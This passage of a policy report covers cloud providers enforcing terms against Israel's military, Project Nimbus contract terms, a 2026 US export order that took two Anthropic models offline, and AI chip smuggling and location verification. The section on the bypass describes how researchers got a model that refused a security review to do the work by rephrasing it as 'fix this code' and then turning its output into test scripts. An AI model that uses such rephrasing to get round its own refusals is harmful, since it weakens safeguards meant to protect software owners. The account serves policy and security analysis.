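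A transfer of that size is hard to hide from the company whose network carries it. Moving 8,000 terabytes in 50 days takes a constant rate of about 15 gigabits a second, and moving them in two weeks takes more than 50. Microsoft doesn't say in its published accounts that it noticed the outflow, and in its 2026 summary it cites "public reporting" for where the ministry planned to take the data. Even if Microsoft did notice, it would have needed some right to keep a customer's files before finishing its review.

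How much the unit lost by leaving also depends on its alternatives. One source told +972 Magazine that using Microsoft's servers cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have, although others said the military couldn't store so much data on its own. A customer that can afford to build its own storage or rent it elsewhere loses some months and convenience when a supplier cuts it off. The AI services may have been harder to replace than the storage, but the public accounts don't specify which ones Microsoft disabled.

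### The local office

Microsoft continued its investigation by examining its own staff. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that a team from headquarters had gone to Israel to examine the sales department that dealt with the defence ministry. The head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, then left, as did several managers in its governance department, and Microsoft temporarily put the Israeli business under its French subsidiary. According to Globes, the local management was accused of not being fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft declined to comment to the newspaper beyond its announcement of Haimovich's departure.

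Microsoft closed its inquiry in early June 2026, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls* (2026). Covington's factual findings hadn't changed since September. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, regular policy reviews as circumstances change, clearer guidance for staff and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. It also promised to re-examine how it manages security clearances in some countries outside the United States. This matters for oversight because an employee with a clearance from the customer's government may know exactly what the customer is doing but be forbidden by law to tell headquarters.

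The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that the summary leaves out the departures in Israel, and that it is still unclear what the military stored and how it used what it stored. The digital-rights group EFF and four other organisations had asked Microsoft on May 7 to publish the investigation's findings. The reforms make Microsoft more likely to hear about misuse from its own employees, but none of those announced gives it a new way to inspect what a state customer does.

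### Project Nimbus

Israel's government buys most of its cloud services under a different kind of contract, Project Nimbus, which supplies ministries and other public bodies. The government chose Google and Amazon over Microsoft for the project in 2021. The two companies agreed to build data centres in Israel to keep government data out of reach of foreign regulators.

Google and Amazon also reportedly gave up the power that Microsoft used. They may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service, according to leaked finance ministry documents described in a +972 Magazine investigation that The Wire republished. The documents include a final version of the contract.

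Under another reported clause, a cloud company must send Israel a payment if a foreign court orders it to hand over Israel's data and forbids it to tell Israel. The amount indicates which country made the request, according to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* adds that the amount corresponds to the country's telephone code. If the reports are right, the clause gives Israel a way to monitor its suppliers.

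Google says its ordinary rules apply to the Nimbus contract. A spokesman told The Intercept (2024) that Google had been "very clear" about the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern it. In another reply, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, Google said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to comply with both. It has also said that the project isn't directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work. But according to a 63-page overview of the contract that Israel published on its procurement site, Israel "adjusted" the suppliers' service agreements, and only the adjusted terms apply.

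Google's statements and the reported contract could both be accurate. "Our terms of service" might mean the adjusted version, and a customer can promise to follow a policy that its supplier has no right to enforce. The overview is firmer evidence because Israel published it, while the reported ban on restricting use comes from leaked documents. But those documents address what the companies may do after a breach, which is the most important question here.

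Google may not learn of a breach. The Intercept (2025) obtained an internal Google report on Nimbus and showed parts of it to León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague. He concluded that the company would have "limited ability to identify and ultimately mitigate these risks". Google declined to answer detailed questions about what it could see of Israel's use. EFF wrote to Google and Amazon to ask how they were keeping their human rights promises. Neither gave a substantive answer, and Amazon didn't acknowledge the letter.

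If Unit 8200 did move its data to Amazon, it left a supplier that could cut it off for one that, under the leaked terms, could not, even if it found the same evidence. The wider defence establishment seems to have moved the same way. According to estimates cited by Globes, its computing units had shifted a significant part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google by May 2026, and Microsoft was left mostly with simple products such as desktop software. The ministry still wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026, on a smaller scale.

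A supplier bound by a clause like the reported one can still physically switch off its service, but enforcing its terms this way would breach the contract, and the supplier may owe damages. Few companies will risk that over a suspicion they can't check.

### Terms to settle before signing

Microsoft's terms specifically forbade "mass surveillance", but customer and supplier can disagree about what that is. The Israeli military says that it acts within international law to counter terrorism. A supplier would find it easier to enforce a rule about facts that somebody can check, such as a ban on keeping any intercepted communications in the leased account. Nobody would then have to decide whether recording a million calls is a proportionate response to a threat. But the ban would also cover interceptions that a court had approved, which a customer might reasonably refuse to give up. Berger asks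 whether a company that objects to the surveillance itself, and not just to hosting it, should also worry about a government's use of Word, Excel or Windows.

Microsoft's privacy promise kept its staff and lawyers from reading the ministry's files. A contract could let someone else audit them, such as an inspector chosen by both sides and cleared by the customer's government to see secrets. The inspector would read a sample and tell the supplier only whether the use fits the contract. An intelligence service may well refuse, and the government could influence the result by threatening to withdraw the inspector's clearance. Still, the supplier would get an answer about compliance, which it can't get from storage bills.

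**Notice and suspension.** Governments have good reason to want warning before a service stops. Berger argues that companies must be extremely careful before they cut off a security agency that depends on them. But warning also gives a customer that is misusing the service time to move. In the Microsoft case, newspaper coverage warned the customer, which reportedly then moved. A contract could let the supplier stop AI tools at once but give the customer another month of access to its stored data. The standard of proof matters as much as the timing. If the supplier may suspend service only after a proven breach but has promised never to look at the data, it may never be able to suspend.

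**Records.** Microsoft could check only its own records after the fact. A supplier that wants to keep this ability should reserve the right to hold records of volumes, locations and services used, whatever it agrees about content. For AI services, these records can show that a customer's use doesn't match its stated purpose, as when a ministry that claims to translate embassy letters is billed for transcribing a million hours of speech. The contract could also require the customer to preserve disputed material once the supplier raises a concern, although the supplier would struggle to enforce this for data already moved off its systems.

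**Other users and subcontractors.** One contract may cover many users. According to a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, those required to use Nimbus include Israel's central bank, its airports authority, a body that develops settlements in the West Bank, and the country's leading arms makers. A supplier that has checked "the government of Israel" has not identified these users. It could require the customer to name each body that gets an account and to pass the same restrictions on to contractors. The supplier's local staff matter here too, since they may be its only employees who meet the users.

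According to +972 Magazine, Israel's justice ministry warned in 2022 that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations could lead to orders restricting services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was working on a similar law. Most of the data in question then went to the Netherlands anyway. Microsoft's managers seem to have considered the legal risk later than Israeli officials did. Storing data in Israel, as under Nimbus, reduces that risk. The contract also has to settle which country's courts would decide whether a suspension was justified. Berger observes that courts in many democracies defer to the government on national security, so if a supplier agrees to be judged in its customer's courts, its right to suspend service may be of little use.

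A buyer with enough bargaining power can get any of these terms removed. Based on the reported facts, Israel did this because two of the world's largest cloud companies wanted the contract.

### The cases that stay private

There are few public cases of providers enforcing their terms against foreign governments. The Guardian described Microsoft's decision as the first known case of its kind, and it is the only one described here in which a provider disabled services under a government's own contract. OpenAI's closure of accounts linked to the Chinese government was an easier decision, because the company doesn't support use from China and had no contract with a Chinese ministry to suspend.

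One case can't show how often providers enforce their terms, and the cases that become public aren't typical. This one came out because insiders talked to reporters, documents leaked, and a war had drawn the world's attention to the customer. Microsoft employees had been protesting, and investors holding $80 million of the company's shares had demanded a review of how it monitors misuse. A ministry in a country with no free press, using a supplier whose staff stay quiet, could do the same for years without outsiders finding out.

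Providers may also refuse governments more often than the public knows. Microsoft disclosed that it gave Israel special emergency support to help rescue hostages after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and that it approved some requests and denied others. These refusals of particular uses became public only because Microsoft mentioned them in a statement defending its record. A company can also decline to bid for a contract, let one lapse or privately persuade a customer to stop. It has little reason to announce any of this, because other governments might then hesitate to buy.

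Commercial incentives also discourage enforcement. In 2023 Microsoft expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to the leaked documents. After enforcing its terms, it reportedly lost much of the defence ministry's cloud business to rivals that had promised not to enforce theirs. If a government orders the cut-off instead, it can bind all the suppliers under its jurisdiction at once, so a supplier that complies doesn't necessarily lose its customer to a domestic rival.

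## What happened when Washington cut off foreign access to two models?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, and no other supplier, to block foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### Eighteen days in June

Since April, Anthropic had been sharing its strongest cybersecurity models with selected organisations through Project Glasswing. About 50 initial partners searched their own software with an early version and found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On June 2 the company announced it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations. The same day, President Trump issued an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new frontier models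 to the government before release.

Anthropic released both models on June 9, Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Within three days, the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials called Anthropic on Friday, June 12. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said that in the first call officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes and gave no details of the problem.

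Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time. From then on, the company needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

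Anthropic disabled both models within hours, while its older models kept running. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the cutoff as the first time the US government enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

On June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

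Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, with a stricter filter and, for most subscribers, a temporary cap on use.

### Sorting people by nationality

The letter applied to people based on their legal status, not their location. US export rules treat anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign. A Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle was therefore foreign, but an American on holiday in Paris and an Indian citizen with a US green card were not. Checking internet addresses would misclassify the engineer and the American, and checking passports would misclassify the green card holder.

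Foreign users are even harder to identify on business accounts. Legion LegalTech, a US company that built its product on Fable 5, had employees in Canada. Anthropic could see Legion's account, but only Legion could say which of its employees were using it. Any foreign lawyers among Legion's customers would have been harder still for Anthropic to identify.

Even a good check for foreign users would make many mistakes at this scale. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If it had checked 200 million users with 99.9 percent accuracy, it would still have misjudged 200,000. Since civil liability for export violations is strict, every foreigner it wrongly let in could have counted as a violation.

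Anthropic might have kept the models on for a few American organisations that it knew well, but each would have had to identify and exclude its own foreign staff that same Friday evening. Reddie remarks that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It certainly put more pressure on the government than a partial one would have. But the terms of the June 26 exemption suggest that the practical difficulty was real. Commerce cleared the foreign employees of every organisation on its list, so access depended on a person's employer, which a developer can check, rather than their nationality.

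With more time, a developer could prepare for another such order by offering a separate service for US persons only and contractually requiring each business customer to check its own staff, as defence contractors already do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. But none of the commitments Anthropic published when the models returned includes such a check. A second letter with the same wording would probably make a public model unavailable to everybody again.

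Washington could therefore end access within hours, but it couldn't cut off only foreigners, let alone a single foreign ministry or company that had misused the model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the shutdown also cut off people Washington wanted to help, including cyber defenders at international partners.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

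The administration and Anthropic describe the same piece of research very differently.

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the workaround gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein, Sacks also said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The letter gave no supporting facts.

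Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws Fable found were minor and already known. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

After reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, Anthropic published more detail on June 30. It acknowledged something its first statement hadn't mentioned, that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it said that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also said that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model.

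If Anthropic's results are right, the reported outputs gave an attacker nothing new. But the technique might still unlock the abilities of Mythos, because solving a problem that Haiku can also solve doesn't show whether it has. A better test would apply the technique to tasks that Mythos can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither Anthropic nor the administration has publicly described such a test.

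The most detailed outside assessment comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs the firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the research paper. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted some. They then proceeded roughly as follows:

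1. They asked Fable 5, Mythos 5 and an Opus model to review the code for security issues. Fable refused.
2. They asked the models to "fix this code" instead, and Fable complied.
3. In several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. A defender has to find a flaw, repair it and check the repair, and she argues that Anthropic can't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. But a script that checks whether a flaw is gone may also show how to exploit it on an unrepaired machine.

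She is reasonably independent, but not completely. Anthropic gave her the paper and asked for her opinion, though she told The Atlantic that the company isn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She had also spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work from an earlier international control on hacking software. According to CyberScoop, other experts also said nobody had shown that the bypass reached dangerous new capabilities. Many of the experts who objected hadn't read the paper, so their agreement with her counts for less.

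The government's own analysis would be the natural check on these claims, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, did not describe the evidence when he spoke to a House committee in July. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. Pressed on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic cites the same center's favourable view of Fable's safeguards. The two claims can be compatible, since strong safeguards may still leave an unacceptable risk.

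The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of the specific technique, because Moussouris read the paper and describes much the same thing. The government may have had other reasons. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a concern that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the bypass, but cites only anonymous sources.

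### Does an answer release the model?

The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new claims in the letter: that the model itself, not only its weights or source code, is a controlled item, and that access to the model is an export.

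For foreigners inside the United States, the second claim depends on the word "release", because a deemed export requires one. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that theoretical access isn't enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends Fable a prompt sees an answer but never the model's weights, design or source code.

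The essay strengthens this argument by comparing hosted models with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which machines run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source from it. A user of a hosted model gets even less than someone with object code, because the user never receives a working copy.

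| What a foreign person in the US receives | Can they run it alone? | What they could work out from it | Is it a deemed export? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled source code | Yes | They already have the design | Yes |
| Object code | Yes | Something like the source code, with much labour | No |
| Weights of a controlled model | Yes, with enough chips | They already have the working model | Probably |
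| Answers from a hosted model | No | An imitation of some abilities, after many requests | Doubtful |

Commerce might reply that distillation turns access into release. Harvard Law Review answers that if the chance of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a controlled release, the chance of distillation shouldn't make access one. Commerce could cite Anthropic's own allegation that Chinese companies had collected 16 million exchanges as evidence that the risk is real. But this would better support requiring a licence for bulk use by suspicious accounts than for a Canadian lawyer asking a single question.

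The letter has a firmer legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to the weights because they are the technology itself, though he notes that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Copying weights to a server abroad would also be a fairly ordinary export, but neither case involves a customer who only sends prompts.

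For customers abroad, the June letter conflicted with Commerce's own past advice. The three BIS opinions that treat remote use as a service were still on its website when the letter went out. The House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which suggests its members thought Commerce still lacked the power to control remote access. When BIS restricted rented chips in November, it tied the licence to shipping the hardware instead of relying on the theory in the June letter.

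Section 744.22 raises a different problem, because Commerce applied a rule about a few countries' military intelligence services to every foreigner. One argument for doing so is that a letter limited to China would have changed little on paper, since Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-controlled companies, and a Chinese intelligence officer would probably use a proxy service to appear to be a customer in Japan. But the officer could equally appear to be an American student, so the same reasoning would justify cutting off Americans, whom the letter did not restrict. Mayer Brown finds that what is publicly known of the models' abilities provides a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented.

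The letter could have avoided the problem of release by arguing that individual answers can be controlled technology. Instead, it controlled the two models by name and didn't say which controlled items their answers would help anyone make or use.

Treasury's sanctions powers aren't an easy substitute either. They already cover some cloud services to Russia, but the statute that grants them bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

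Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review, which had the letter's wording, calls its legal backing "novel and uncertain". The Review's judgement deserves more weight because the letter covers the whole world but relies on a rule for specific countries.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech sued the federal government in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). In its complaint, Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, called the model integral to its platform, and argued that the government had exceeded its statutory powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also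 raised the argument about informational materials.

Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case after access returned, so the suit ended without a ruling on whether remote access to a model is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying that the case had never been just about Legion and that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

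This leaves Commerce free to issue another letter. A customer can challenge it in court, but the June order lasted 18 days, and few courts could decide a new question of export law that quickly. An emergency injunction might come sooner, though judges tend to be cautious about blocking orders issued on national security grounds.

Few officials outside Commerce would have to agree to another letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters don't need their formal approval. He added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the path that the June executive order describes as voluntary.

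### The terms of return

Lutnick announced the end of the controls in a post on X, which Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes. He wrote that BIS had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. The Next Web reports that in return Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government when it finds malicious use.

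Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. It promised to give government evaluators earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with help from its technical staff. It also promised to notify the government of significant bypasses of the safeguards and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports before publishing them. It offered computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and said it would work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

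These promises affect foreign customers even though none is about foreigners. If a foreign customer's conduct looks like a pattern of misuse, Anthropic may now report it to Washington, which would then learn something about the customer's work. The published terms don't say whether Anthropic would tell the customer.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on four things:

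- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same. With such a scale, the two sides might have argued on June 12 about something more specific than whether the company was taking the problem seriously. It would not have settled the matter, since they disagreed about how far the technique went.

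It is still unclear which of these steps persuaded the government. Axios noted after the June 26 letter that nobody had explained how Anthropic had dealt with Amazon's concerns. Anthropic trained a new filter, but it says the filter mainly blocks a technique that was never very dangerous.

OpenAI limited a release in the same period without receiving any such letter. On June 26 it said that, at the administration's request, GPT-5.6 would go first to selected partners approved by the US government, according to Wingrove and Metz in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model gets approval from Trump admin*. OpenAI had good reason to agree, since its rival had just lost two models in an evening.

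### Trusted partners after the controls

From June 30, foreign organisations no longer needed a licence to use Mythos 5. But Anthropic at first restored access only for US organisations, and said it was coordinating with the government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad. Foreign members of Glasswing therefore had to wait, although no published rule barred them from using the model.

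The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access in September. It was already negotiating with Anthropic before the June letter, and Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on "secure access" arrangements, so the American order explains only part of the delay. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA may use the model only for defence and didn't receive the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on September 1.

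Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release either. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this, but nobody has confirmed it. OpenAI let the institute test its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, just before releasing it publicly. That makes a general American ban on sharing new models with the British less likely, but Washington could still have made a request about Mythos 5.1 alone.

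In one respect, an informal arrangement like this is harder for a foreign partner to deal with than a licence requirement. With a licence, there is a stated review policy, and whoever applies gets an answer. A partner waiting for Mythos 5.1 has no published criteria to meet and can't tell whether the developer or the US government is causing the delay.

Choosing partners by name solves the problem that took both models offline in June. Anthropic knows it is serving ENISA and can cut it off without affecting anyone else. But it can do this only for a small group. Moussouris, writing for Luta Security after Fable's return, predicted that most organisations that need such help will never qualify for Mythos, and that Fable's stricter filter will block some of their defensive work.

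A rule that allows only defensive use is also hard to enforce, for the same reason as a limit on what the ministry may translate. Finding a flaw in a power company's software is the first step in both fixing the software and attacking it.

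## Can exported chips still be tracked and controlled?

Nobody can remotely shut off an ordinary chip that has already gone to a buyer abroad, whereas Anthropic was able to take two models offline in an evening in June 2026 because it still held them. The government that licensed the chip's sale relies on the buyer's promises, occasional visits and the seller's fear of penalties. Smugglers seem to have got hundreds of thousands of chips past these controls, so chip makers and Congress have turned to software that can estimate a chip's location.

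### What the buyer promises

An exporter of controlled goods usually asks the buyer for an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what. The House Select Committee on the CCP says the licence conditions for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China include caps on volume, screening of customers, controls on remote access and independent testing in the United States. The testing takes place before the chips leave, so it can confirm what they are but not where they go afterwards. These conditions may matter less now. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia said in November 2026 it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

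An end-user statement works best when the buyer has a reputation and future orders to lose. It does little against a company set up to make a few purchases and then disappear.

Someone therefore has to visit customers' sites. Nvidia sends staff to some of them after delivery, but not always to look for smuggling. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory Nvidia inspection, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. The inspectors were there to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips among those smuggled to China.

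US officials can also inspect sites, but this is hard in China. According to a House letter quoted by the Select Committee, officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to visit Chinese factories that use American chipmaking equipment. Permission can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security staff escort the officials. Inspectors of licensed AI chips would probably face similar obstacles.

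### Counting what went missing

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS working paper, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggling would have supplied about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year.

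The method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The Wall Street Journal had reported more than 70 distributors, which gives some idea of the number of sellers. Sales per seller are much less certain. According to Epoch AI's description of the model, an average seller might sell anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, which accounts for much of the range in the result.

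Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings that gave stock figures implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. Sellers have reasons to exaggerate, and Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI later estimated that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At 660,000, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total computing power. Epoch AI used two methods to reach this estimate. One follows Grunewald and Fist's method. The other starts with the chips that prosecutors and reporters say were smuggled, subtracts some for false allegations and scales up the rest to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's middle guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, but it considers anything from 10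 to 80 percent plausible, so each detected chip could represent anywhere from 1.25 to 10 smuggled chips.

The two routes gave medians of 700,000 and 530,000, which are fairly close given how uncertain both are. A third estimate, ChinaTalk's 452,000, adds little independent support because it started from the CNAS figure for 2024.

Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and no court has found that either took place.

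In the larger case, US prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million of servers reached China, but other passages suggest that at least half of the total did.

The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the difference of 50,000 as possible diversion, though the missing chips may not be in China. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Singapore found insufficient evidence that a former managing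 director had committed an offence, but said she had given inaccurate information, as Eurasia Review's *The Nvidia Affair* reports. Singapore's wider investigation continues.

Public records show far less than this. The research group C4ADS traced 56 chips worth $1.7 million that Chinese institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The group also found $13.4 million of chips that passed through Southeast Asia and India over four years. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chip, so its totals are minimums.

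### Prosecutions and penalties

The table combines the Select Committee's list of cases with figures from Grunewald and Fist and from Epoch AI. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports the October arrest.

| Date | Case | Alleged goods | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore, diversion of Dell and Super Micro servers | $390 million of servers | Nine arrests, charges against three people |
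| August 2025 | ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Tens of millions of dollars of chips, in at least 21 shipments | Charges against two people |
| November 2025 | Janford Realtor, Tampa | About 400 A100 chips | Charges against four people |
| December 2025 | Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | One guilty plea, charges against two others |
| March 2026 | Super Micro co-founder and two associates | $2.5 billion of servers | Indictment |
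| March 2026 | Orders through Thai front companies | 750 servers worth $170 million, attempted | Charges against three people |
| October 2026 | Servers with shipping papers for Malaysia and Singapore | More than $300 million of servers | One arrest |

The Select Committee's list, which ends in March 2026, includes only one guilty plea. Trials take time, so the lack of convictions is little evidence of how strong the cases are. But a chip can be used in China for years before a court reaches a verdict.

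Exporters face less risk than these cases might suggest. Grunewald and Fist explain that prosecutors must prove a wilful violation to win a criminal case. A company can be civilly liable for a violation it didn't know about, but BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company without proof that it knew. Companies therefore have an incentive to do only the minimum checks.

Fines may not deter smugglers either. For a large deal, the law caps the civil fine at twice the value of the transaction. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and resells them for $150 million to $200 million, a markup that Epoch AI considers possible. If the authorities caught a quarter of such deals and always imposed the maximum fine of $200 million, the expected fine would be $50 million. On average, the smuggler would break even by selling at $150 million and make $50 million by selling at $200 million. This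 estimate leaves out prison and seized goods, which matter most when the smuggler lives somewhere American prosecutors can reach.

### Six officers

BIS polices all US exports with both civilian and military uses, not just chips. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* puts BIS's staff at fewer than 600 and its budget at just under $200 million. According to Grunewald and Fist, the bureau had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in 2025. They calculate that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double the bureau's annual enforcement budget.

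The chips go to countries where those officers are most overstretched. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were all among the eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies.

Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 servers if each held eight. An inspector who checked one server a minute would need about seven working weeks to count every chip by hand.

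A random sample is much quicker. If 37 percent of the servers were missing, the size of the reported gap, an inspector who asked to see the machines matching ten serial numbers picked at random from the import records would have about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Small thefts are harder to catch this way. If only 1 percent were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 machines to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

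Inspecting a sample works only if the inspector has a reliable list of what the buyer should own and picks from it without warning. Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which would supply the list. The inspector also has to check that the machines are real. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants used dummy servers and fabricated documents to deceive auditors. Video calls cost less than visits, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a company can stage them or generate the video with AI.

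Insiders may be a cheaper source of information than inspectors, as the Microsoft case suggests. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report export violations (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The House had not yet acted on it. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* suggests starting earlier in the supply chain, with certified distributors and approved shipping companies that report to BIS.

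### What a signal's delay can prove

A modern Nvidia data-centre chip can prove its identity with a secret key that stays inside it. To check the chip's location, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Erich Grunewald, in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, explains that officials can then rule out any location too far away for a reply to arrive that fast.

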